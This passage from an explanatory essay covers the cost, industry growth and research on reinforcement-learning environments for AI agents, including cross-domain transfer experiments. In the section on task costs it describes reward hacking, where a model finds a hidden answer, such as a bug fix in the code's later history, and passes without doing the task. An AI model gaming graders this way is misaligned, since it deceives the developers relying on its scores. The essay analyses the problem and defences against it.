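After about two passes of training on 353 tasks in five environments, the model's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 58.8 to 68.0 percent. The held-out tasks used the same five applications, so the result does not show whether the model could work in an unfamiliar application.

### What tasks cost and how they go wrong

Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories around the start of 2026. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task could reach $20,000. The environment costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. A copy can support hundreds of tasks.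 If it is used for 200, the simple copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive use.

The interviewees worried more about quality than price. Builders can find specialists fairly easily, but have trouble keeping them motivated and making sure they don't use a chatbot to write the tasks. One laboratory researcher complained about the many useless, buggy copies of websites that builders had generated with AI.

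Their main concern was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. In a coding environment made from an old bug, for instance, the model may be able to look up the programmers' fix in the code's later history. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such gaps. Reward hacking also makes coverage look wider than it is, because a model that has learned to find the hidden answer passes the task but is no more useful to a firm that needs its bugs fixed.

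Some environments have the opposite fault and reject correct work. In EchoStay, a faulty control for setting the number of guests made some bookings impossible. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that an agent could complete from 48 to 78 percent. In a copy of a team messaging program, the grader no longer matched the data, so only 34 percent of the tasks could be graded properly until Pandya and colleagues repaired it. Training in environments with such faults could teach a model to avoid actions that work in real software.

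They also found that training in a poor environment may make a model perform worse. They trained one model on short, self-contained tasks and another on tasks whose early steps affected the later ones, then tested both on the real recipe site Allrecipes. Success fell from 80 to 75 percent with the first kind of training and rose from 80 to 85 percent with the second. The test had only a few dozen tasks, so each change amounts to a couple of tasks.

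In 2026 the industry grew quickly and moved towards simulating whole workplaces. In July, Mercor, which supplies laboratories with specialist contractors, bought the environment builder Deeptune, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. In the same month Bespoke Labs announced $40 million in funding. Bespoke Labs builds imitation firms with code, support tickets, email and Slack conversations, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Plato, a start-up that raised $16 million in October, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs. To make reward hacking harder, Plato checks both the result and how the agent reached it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

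The sums have also grown. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By October 2026 a single supplier, micro1, planned to spend $1 billion in twelve months on company data for training agents (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). In December the Paris start-up Ooak, which licenses company data and builds simulated offices, said its annualised revenue exceeded $100 million (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). These figures show that demand is strong, but they don't show what a task now costs or whether the training helps with jobs nobody has simulated.

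### More attempts, more tasks or new rules

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to add training: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks for the same environment, and creating environments with different rules. For example, a tax firm could have its model attempt the same returns again, add new kinds of return in the same software, or switch to another country's software, with different commands, error messages and tax law.

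They define an environment's rules by what an agent can detect:

$$\mathcal{K}_E(o', y \mid h, a)$$

This is the probability that the agent will next observe $o'$ and receive feedback $y$, given everything it has observed and done so far, $h$, and its latest action, $a$. A new task changes the goal but not these probabilities. Rewriting the tax program in another programming language would not change them either if the program behaved the same afterwards, so the rewrite would not count as a new environment.

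Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need practice with changing rules to learn how to work out unfamiliar ones. Under fixed rules, an agent can do well with a fixed strategy. A similar difference separates CoinRun, whose thousands of levels all had the same rules, from DeepMind's later worlds with hidden rules that the agent had to discover. Zhang and colleagues do not test their position, and they accept that more tasks under fixed rules may be enough for a product whose software rarely changes.

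Pandya and colleagues increased the number of recorded attempts from 6,400 to about 20,000 while keeping the same environments. Success on one test with live websites barely changed, from 54.8 to 55.6 percent, and on another it fell from 40.1 to 37.2 percent. When they instead added environments, results on the first live test kept improving. New environments also bring new tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new rules. The model was also imitating a stronger one, GPT-5.4, and more attempts might help for longer in RL, where a model learns from its own mistakes.

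### How much practice, and at what price

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (June 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, estimate how much practice a much larger RL effort would need. They compare the RL of the time to language modelling before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned each model for a narrow purpose and it performed poorly outside that purpose. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Mechanize sells environments, so it would profit if laboratories adopted this view.

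Their calculation starts with DeepSeek-R1, a model that DeepSeek trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each, the total is

$$600{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 50{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 5.7 \text{ years}$$

They round this to six years of 8,760 hours each, with no breaks for sleep. The RL run took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, while one as large as the pretraining of a leading model would take about $6 \times 10^{26}$, a thousand times as many. If practice grows in proportion to computation, the larger run would involve about 6,000 years of it. Barnett and colleagues think 10,000 years is probably the right order of magnitude, and compare it to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *GTA V*.

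The calculation assumes that future models will attempt each task as many times as R1 did. If they made ten times as many attempts of the same length, a tenth as many tasks would use the same amount of computing. More importantly, the estimate measures how many tasks would use up the available computing, which may be very different from how many a model needs to generalise. Nobody has found a threshold for office work like the one Raventós and colleagues found for regression.

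Even so, the estimate allows a rough calculation of the price. Six thousand years is about 52.6 million hours. If each task takes a person $L$ hours and costs $p(L)$ dollars to make, the bill is

$$B = \frac{52.6 \text{ million}}{L} \times p(L)$$

Suppose a four-hour task costs $1,000, which is within the range that Barber and Denain report. The bill for longer tasks then depends on how their price compares:

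| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Bill if every task costs $1,000 | Bill if price rises in proportion to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 13.1 million | $13.1 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 40 hours | 1.3 million | $1.3 billion | $13.1 billion |

Longer tasks save money only if their price rises more slowly than their length. If a 40-hour task cost about $3,200, the total would be $4.2 billion. If it cost more than $10,000, long tasks would cost more overall than short ones. Assuming 10,000 years instead of 6,000 raises every figure by two-thirds.

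At $1 billion a year, a bill of $13.1 billion would take about 13 years to pay. But Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026 alone, so the largest companies could afford the bill if they thought the approach would work. They can also use the same tasks to train several models.

The price of a task probably rises with its length. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, give one reason: longer tasks use more computing. They suppose that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, producing 500,000 tokens in each, and that the laboratory could instead have sold those tokens to customers for $15 per million. One training run then uses $480 of computing on that task, and five runs use $2,400. A laboratory spending that much would be foolish to save a few hundred dollars by buying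 a badly made task. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, a few months later, were mostly lower. Mechanize has an interest in this argument too, since it gives buyers a reason to pay more.

Another drawback of longer tasks is that the same amount of practice contains fewer of them, a tenth as many if each takes 40 hours instead of four. In Google's instruction-tuning experiments, performance on held-out tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks. If RL behaves similarly, a laboratory that uses longer tasks to save money could lose some of the benefit of variety. However, a model can't learn to manage a week's work by practising only short jobs.

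### Whether each skill has to be trained in

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the purchases are a sign that AGI is not close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them on Excel and web browsers beforehand, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. If models won't soon learn this way, he argues, AGI is not imminent.

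Patel's main example comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable. The model would have to be trained for the way one particular laboratory prepares its slides, then trained again for the biologist's next small task. He argues that every job involves many such judgements each day, which differ between workplaces and even from one day to the next, so no set of skills chosen in advance could automate a whole job.

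Patel also infers from what the laboratories buy that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly. If they planned to build an automated AI researcher first and let it solve the problem of learning, as some people expect, that researcher would not need to make a consultant's slides. The inference is weak, because a company that sells an office assistant wants it to make good slides this year, whatever the company expects in five years.

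The dilemma isn't conclusive either. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on common tools rather than have every copy learn them separately. Even a system that learned as well as a person would be more useful if it already knew Excel. His argument about local tasks is stronger, because nobody can train a model in advance on the practices of a laboratory they have never heard of.

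Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related criticism when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. He expected that student to have a worse career than one who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He suspected that companies design their RL training with public benchmarks in mind, which could explain why models get excellent scores and then make strange mistakes in ordinary use.

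Dario Amodei answered this kind of objection in his own interview with Patel. He said that Anthropic uses a broad collection of RL tasks to make the model generalise, as he believes broader text did for GPT-2. It does not intend to teach the model every possible skill, just as pretraining does not show it every possible sentence. He recalled giving an early model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

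He also said that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time. This doesn't count against Patel, because practice should improve performance on the practised tasks. His more relevant claim is that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. He was slightly less sure about work that is very hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He agreed that models need far more data than people do, and called this a genuine puzzle. His tentative explanation is that training does some of what evolution did for humans, who are not born as blank slates.

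Amodei's reply works better against Sutskever than against Patel. Sutskever's first student practiced for one contest, while the laboratories are buying tasks from many professions, and that variety might produce whatever the second student had. Patel's biologist example is different because the model would have to learn from a few corrections after training. Amodei points out that models can learn from material in a long prompt, but a new technician would also remember the corrections the next month, and a model would need continual learning to do the same.

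Researchers could test these views by counting the training tasks it takes to bring a model up to a fixed standard in each new profession. If Amodei is right, this number will fall as the model trains on more professions, and will eventually reach zero for some of them. If the hundredth profession takes as many tasks as the tenth, and scores hardly move in professions that nobody has bought tasks for, Patel and Sutskever are right about this kind of training. Researchers would have to start from the same pretrained model each time, since better pretraining could also reduce the number. The size of the market can't settle the dispute, because laboratories will buy a great many tasks whether every skill needs its own training or they only need to buy until they have a broad enough collection for models to generalise.

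A second test could use the biologist's slides. Researchers would give a model and a new technician the same explanation and slides, then count how many corrections each needs to match an experienced colleague. If broad RL in other subjects steadily reduced the number of corrections the model needed, that would support Amodei's view for the kind of task Patel has in mind.

### Environments written by AI

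Training tasks would cost much less if AI systems made them. Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model gets a detailed description of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. The original program supplies the correct behaviour, so nobody has to judge quality, and there is plenty of software to copy. However, writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that this training alone would teach a model to manage people or plan outside software.

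Other researchers have automated the construction of new environments. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, used language models to produce 191 of them, with about 7,000 scenarios. The process runs as follows:

1. A model reads existing collections of tasks and infers what sort of system each task would need. A request to cancel an order, for example, implies a shop's order system.
2. It plans the system's data, rules and commands, then writes the program.
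3. One model sends the program 100 test commands, some of them deliberately wrong, and another checks whether it responds properly. The researchers discard any environment that passes fewer than 85 percent of these checks.
4. A model fills the environment with data and writes challenging tasks based on them.
5. For each task, it writes a list of conditions that should hold at the end and a small program to check each one. The reward is the share of conditions that an attempt satisfies.

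Training in these environments improved models' results on three separate tests of using software tools over many steps.

Automatically built environments often contain shortcuts that make a task easier than intended. For example, a task may ask an agent to write a difficult function when the environment already includes one, so the agent only has to change a single number. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) have an agent that took no part in building the task try to solve it. Their system compares the work this agent did with the work the task was supposed to require, then rebuilds the environment to remove any shortcut. The system produced 1,535 environments in 25 professional fields. A model with 27 billion parameters, trained to imitate 2,852 recorded solutions, improved on all 12 benchmarks in the study, which covered coding,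 workplace tasks and general reasoning.

In principle, a system could use these methods to widen its own range of tasks. It would pick a kind of work it did badly, build an environment for it, practise there, and then use its improved abilities to build harder environments. Pandya and colleagues already run part of this cycle. Their agents build an application, test it, sort the faults by cause and repair them, partly guided by the failures of the model being trained. People still supervise the process and write the first examples of what each environment should contain.

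So far, much of the gain in these studies has come from copying a stronger model. Zou and colleagues' model imitated DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Imitating GPT-5.4 raised Pandya and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model from 36.5 to 67.1 percent across their tests, still below GPT-5.4's 80.7. Copying makes an existing ability cheaper to run but doesn't extend what the best system can do. RL could take a model past its teacher, because the model learns from its own attempts, but it didn't in Pandya and colleagues' experiment. Their model reached 68.0 percent after RL, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 78 percent on other tasks in the same five applications.

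A system that widens itself also needs graders that can correctly judge tasks it can't yet do. This is sometimes possible because setting a problem can be easier than solving it. A model that fills a database with bookings has the data to identify the cheapest flat, even if it would struggle to find that flat by clicking through the website. But if the model gets a tax rule wrong, it may write the same mistake into both the software and the grader, and training will then reward the mistake. Correcting it requires outside information, such as the tax authority's decisions or a company's records. That may be why micro1 is paying so much for company data when software has become cheap to generate. According to Constantin, the company is looking for "exceptions that require judgment".

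Building training environments cheaply could also weaken Patel's argument about local tasks, which depends on training being too much trouble to set up for one laboratory's slides. Jiang and colleagues' coding agent already builds environments cheaply for web games. If an AI system could set up training for the biologist's slides in an afternoon, it might be worth doing even for a task that small, and the system could do her task without learning it the way a technician does. She would still have to label enough slides to train and test the system, and perhaps more when the laboratory changed its stain.

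## Experiments on whether training in one domain helps in another

Patel and Amodei disagree about how much reinforcement learning in some domains improves a model in others. Researchers have tested this on a small scale with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They train a model in one or a few domains and compare its scores in other domains before and after. Training in one domain often changes scores in others, but whether they rise or fall, and by how much, depends on both the model and the domains.

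### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained to reason on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other domains. Since these models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained copies of a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

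*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six training domains. It introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, in which a model predicts what a program will do without running it. The researchers trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 17 tasks. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training came from other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only after training in the same domain.

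The researchers link this difference to pretraining, since the web contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three domains. In familiar domains, RL may mostly draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining, while in unfamiliar ones it has to teach new skills. If so, transfer will be weakest for work that is rarely documented on the web, including much of the office work that laboratories are now buying environments for.

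Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Training lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. Each model therefore went through the problems about twice and made about 1.6 million attempts. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

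The models then took 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. On 8 of those 14, the two models moved in opposite directions. These are some of the scores before and after training, in percent:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
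| Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions within a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Two of the eight reversals involve a change of less than one point, but in the other six both models' scores changed by more than two points. Both models got worse at following instructions and spotting false statements, and did worse on two tests of refusing harmful requests, so training only on mathematics slightly weakened their safety behaviour.

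The comparison does not show which difference between the models caused the reversals. Qwen had not been instruction-tuned, and its very low starting score on questions within a conversation suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Some of its gains may therefore come from learning to answer questions at all. Gemma also learned less mathematics, gaining two to four points on three of the tests and nothing on the fourth. Repeating the experiment with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen would help separate these explanations.

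Some of the losses look like changes in behavior rather than lost abilities. In one tool-use task, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls. Before training, it made the one correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request, then made up further turns of the conversation and repeated the request, and the grader marked it wrong. A user would still be worse off, but a little training on tool use might fix this kind of fault.

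Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the same mathematics with 5,000 coding problems added. It scored 30.2 percent on programming contests, compared with 23.6 percent for the copy trained only on mathematics. It also did better on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, scoring 46.2 percent while the mathematics-only copy scored 33.1 percent, although both had trained for the same number of steps.

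For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen on 10. This agrees with Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation does more damage than RL, but the comparison was uneven. Fine-tuning used a step size 50 times as large as RL did, and it raised Qwen's AIME score to 63.0 percent, almost twice what RL achieved. Both fine-tuned models also scored zero on a test that requires yes-or-no answers, which suggests they had stopped answering in the required form.

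### How the same training can help one task and harm another

To see what RL had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared solutions from Qwen before and after the mathematics training. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from each version and had another language model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, 8 of the 16 original answers used an efficient search through a sorted list, and the rest used two other methods. After training, all 16 used the efficient search.

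They then proved a theorem about a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL shifts this model towards the strategies that worked in training. For a new task, let $S$ be the set of strategies that training favours, $V$ the set of strategies that work on the task, and $\pi_0$ the original model's probability of picking from a set. At the end of training, the probability of picking a strategy that works is

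$$P(\text{works}) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap V)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Training eliminates every strategy outside $S$ and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Performance on a task improves if the strategies that work for it make up a larger share of $S$ than of the original mixture, and declines if they make up a smaller share.

Suppose the original model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours B and C. Training eliminates A, so B rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and C to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. What happens to a new task depends on what it needs:

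| Strategies that work on the task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The last task loses even though one of its strategies survives, because A had provided most of its successes.

The same mechanism can improve one model's performance on a task and worsen another's. In an example with a fourth strategy, D, either A or C works on the task, and training again favours B and C, eliminating A and D. If a model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A to D, its chance of picking a working strategy falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If it starts with 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, its chance rises from 0.4 to 0.75, because most of the probability that training removed was on D, which doesn't work on the task.

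For a new task, each training problem adds to the score of every strategy that works on that problem. It adds more when the model's internal descriptions of the problem and the new task overlap more. $S$ contains the strategies with the highest total score. Before training is complete, the model shifts only partly towards these strategies. For example, suppose there is one training problem and its overlap with the new task is 0.5. If training makes strategy B four times as likely relative to strategy A on that problem, B becomes only twice as likely relative to A on the new task, since $4^{0.5} = 2$.

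The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The model has a fixed list of strategies. Training changes how often it picks each one but can't add to the list.
- The model's internal description of each problem stays the same throughout training. In a real network, training changes these descriptions.
- The model can adjust its choice of strategy on each training problem separately. This requires a large number of adjustable values compared with the number of problems.
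- The model can learn to reach correct answers with every strategy that works on the training problems.
- Training proceeds in extremely small steps until nothing changes any more, with an almost negligible penalty for departing from the original model.

Predicting a test score, rather than the choice of strategy, also requires assuming that training does not change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new task. This assumption is doubtful for closely related tasks, where practice should improve execution too.

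The theorem fits the mixed results, but Cheng and colleagues applied it after they had the results. They did not predict which scores would fall by first working out which strategies each test needs. Researchers could test the theorem by making such predictions for a narrow set of coding problems, where they can list the main algorithms and count how often the original model uses each.

After training on mathematics and code, Qwen no longer solved some coding problems it had solved before, though it improved on others. In one problem, the task is to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen originally solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After the training, it failed all 1,024 times because every program was too slow. On another problem, about switching on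 lamps, it went from no successes to 74. Across all 377 contest problems, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent, while the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 238 to 228.

The assumption of a fixed list of strategies matters most for the proposal to widen a system through RL. If RL only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, then pretraining limits what RL can add. The experiments don't settle whether this is so. After mathematics training, 12.7 percent of Qwen's answers used a strategy that none of its 16 original answers to the same question had used. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Either result could come from strategies that were present but rare, since a strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts has only about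 a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,024. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because a firm gets little from a method that its model uses so rarely.

### Which domains help others

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, measured transfer between six domains similar to Guru's. They trained small models for two passes on 1,000 problems from one domain, then tested them on all six. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for training on mathematics. The earlier Guru study had found that simulation needed its own training, so transfer to simulation seems to depend heavily on which other domain a model is trained on.

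Training on all six domains together gave better results in every domain than training on any single domain, even the one being tested. The mixture had six times as many problems as each single-domain set, but only 1,000 from each domain. The gain in mathematics, for example, therefore came either from the content of the other five domains' problems or from more practice at giving answers in a form that a program can check.

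Yang and colleagues tried to detect transfer while training was under way. Each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which the error on domain $i$ rises fastest. The effect on the error $L_j$ in another domain is approximately

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive and the step reduces the error in both domains. If they point in opposing directions, reducing the error in one domain increases it in the other.

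The gradient for tables pointed slightly the same way as those for simulation, science and logic. The gradients for mathematics and code pointed slightly away from nearly all the others, and furthest from each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already taught the models so much mathematics and code that further training only refined specialised skills. All these relationships were weak, with most pairs of gradients between about 81 and 99 degrees apart, where 90 degrees means no relationship.

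Yang and colleagues chose the domain for each step by favouring domains whose gradients agreed with the rest. Average accuracy over the six domains reached 33.9 percent on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 31.8 percent when they chose domains at random. On Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 31.3 percent, compared with 29.2 percent. The method added less than 1 percent to the training time, so a builder with a fixed budget can get somewhat more transfer by choosing domains this way.

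However, the gradients were a poor predictor of performance in mathematics and code. The new method chose these two domains less often than random selection did, but the Llama model's score on a standard mathematics test was five points higher. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with a larger Qwen model, adding code problems improved mathematics considerably. A gradient predicts the effect of one small training step, and the combined effect of many steps can be quite different.

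Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied tasks that take many actions. Working mainly at Meta, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the other three. One environment was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck. The others simulated household tasks, an online shop and a science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, so the researchers first had it imitate recorded attempts from the laboratory, the household and the shop. The table gives its success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

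| Trained in | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues found that training a model in any one of four environments made it worse in the other three. Its laboratory score fell from 18.0 to 13.0 after training on Sokoban and to 10.0 after training on the more realistic household tasks. They emphasise that Sokoban transferred better to the laboratory, but this means only that the score fell less. The results don't count against realistic training environments in general, because the laboratory is also realistic and training there reduced performance the least overall.

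The researchers looked for other properties that might explain the ranking. In Sokoban and the laboratory, the model has to read a lot of text at each step and plan a long series of actions. The household descriptions are about half as long as Sokoban's, and shopping takes fewer steps. Sokoban training did less damage elsewhere than household or shopping training, and not simply because the model learned less from it. When the researchers doubled the Sokoban training, the model improved more at Sokoban than household training had improved it at household tasks, and the damage elsewhere was still smaller. With only four environments, many other properties could explain the ranking equally well, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative.

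They tested the role of text more directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read during training. With these details, training in the shop raised the household score above its starting value, to 25.8 percent, compared with 17.0 percent after training without them. Most other scores were also higher than after training without the details, but remained below their starting values. Learning to ignore distractions probably helps in many settings, and adding them takes almost no extra effort.

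### Adding environments and varying the software

These experiments used one environment at a time or a handful of domains. Someone widening a system also needs to know how much each further environment adds. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to build 85 environments with 842 software tools, in fields such as finance, travel and office work. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on 2,575 conversations in these environments, partly by imitation and partly with RL. They then tested the models on benchmarks that other teams had built. On one that requires using tools over several turns of conversation, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.5 to 48.5 percent.

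Xu and colleagues repeated the training with random selections of 50 and 75 environments. The score rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, which they describe as diminishing returns. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment contributed equally, the second gain would be 40 percent as large as the first, so the gain per environment fell only if the second gain was smaller than that.

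The researchers plotted the scores for 50 and 75 environments without giving the numbers, so the gain per environment is uncertain. The experiment could hardly have settled the matter anyway. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of environments, as they did with the number of tasks in Google's instruction-tuning experiments, the ratio of the second gain to the first should be

$$\frac{\log(85/75)}{\log(75/50)} \approx 0.31$$

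To distinguish diminishing returns from constant ones, the experiment would have to distinguish a gain 31 percent as large as the first from one 40 percent as large. If the first gain was 2 points, the two would differ by less than 0.2 points, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. Doubling the number of environments several times, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, would be a much better test.

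Comparisons with other collections suggest that the number of environments matters less than what they contain. Agent World Model, a collection of 526 environments, raised the same 4-billion-parameter model only to 40.8 percent on the multi-turn test, while EnvScaler's 191 raised it to 45.0. These collections also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the comparison can't show which feature caused the difference. After Xu and colleagues' training, which covered seven fields but not telecommunications, all three model sizes scored lower on a test of customer support for a telephone company. The largest model dropped from 21.9 to 13.2 percent.

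Training in a single detailed environment can also improve work elsewhere. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated computer-parts retailer in which a model handles customer support. The model uses 23 tools to search and change more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. Specialists wrote the tasks and the criteria for each one. During training, a second language model checked each attempt, and the reward was the share of criteria the attempt met.

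The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 tasks. On 150 held-out tasks from the same company, the share it completed without missing any criterion rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent. It also improved on benchmarks from other teams:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making several tool requests at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Customer service for another retailer | 68.7 | 76.1 |
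| Long tasks in 32 other applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8 | 25.6 |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these tests because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading students' coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. After training, GLM 4.6 completed 19 tasks in all three of its runs, up from 10. It also took more steps on average, 33 instead of 28, so part of what carried over may be a habit of checking more before finishing.

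The authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI laboratories, so the company benefits if customers believe that detailed environments produce general skills. They credit the transfer to the quality, variety and realism of their environment, but they did not train the model in a simplified version for comparison. They used only one base model. All the outside tests involved using tools, so the results don't show whether the model became worse at mathematics, writing or refusing harmful requests, as Cheng and colleagues' models did at some tasks.

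Liu and colleagues also trained their 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time, and it got worse everywhere else. GLM 4.6 is about 45 times as large, which may have left more room for new skills. Its tests were also closer to its training, since searching records and filling in requests work much the same way in many programs. Nobody has trained the smaller model in Corecraft and GLM 4.6 on Sokoban, which would separate these two explanations.

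Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks the same and varied the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its work. They divided it into five parts: the standing instructions, the format of the tools, the feedback after each action, the method for shortening a long history, and the procedure the model must follow. Each part had three versions, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that each version of one part appeared exactly twice with each version of every other part.

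They trained Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on general computer tasks and tested them on three other sets of tasks. Some tests used 18 combinations that the models had not practised with. Others used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, which had played no part in the training. The average success rates for the smaller model, with one of the two RL methods they tried, were:

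| Training | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| One harness | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |

Training with one harness mostly improved the model's work under similar software. It helped much less in Claude Code, where it slightly lowered the score on the hardest set of tasks. With the same number of training steps, varying the harness raised the average score across all the tests in each of the four comparisons, by 3.0 to 9.2 points.

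This is a partial test of Zhang, Kong and colleagues' view that agents need practice with changing rules. New tool formats and feedback count as new rules by their definition, even though the tasks stay the same. The result suggests that developers can get more from existing tasks with little extra effort by varying the formats and feedback. It also makes the other experiments on agents harder to interpret. A model may fail in a new domain because it can't do the work or because it isn't used to the software, and a test that changes both at once can't show which is the cause.

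### What small open models can tell us about frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and trained them very little. One of Yang and colleagues' main runs took about 28 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, or at most about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The RL run for DeepSeek-R1 used about 6,000 times as many. Leading laboratories also train on far more than six domains.

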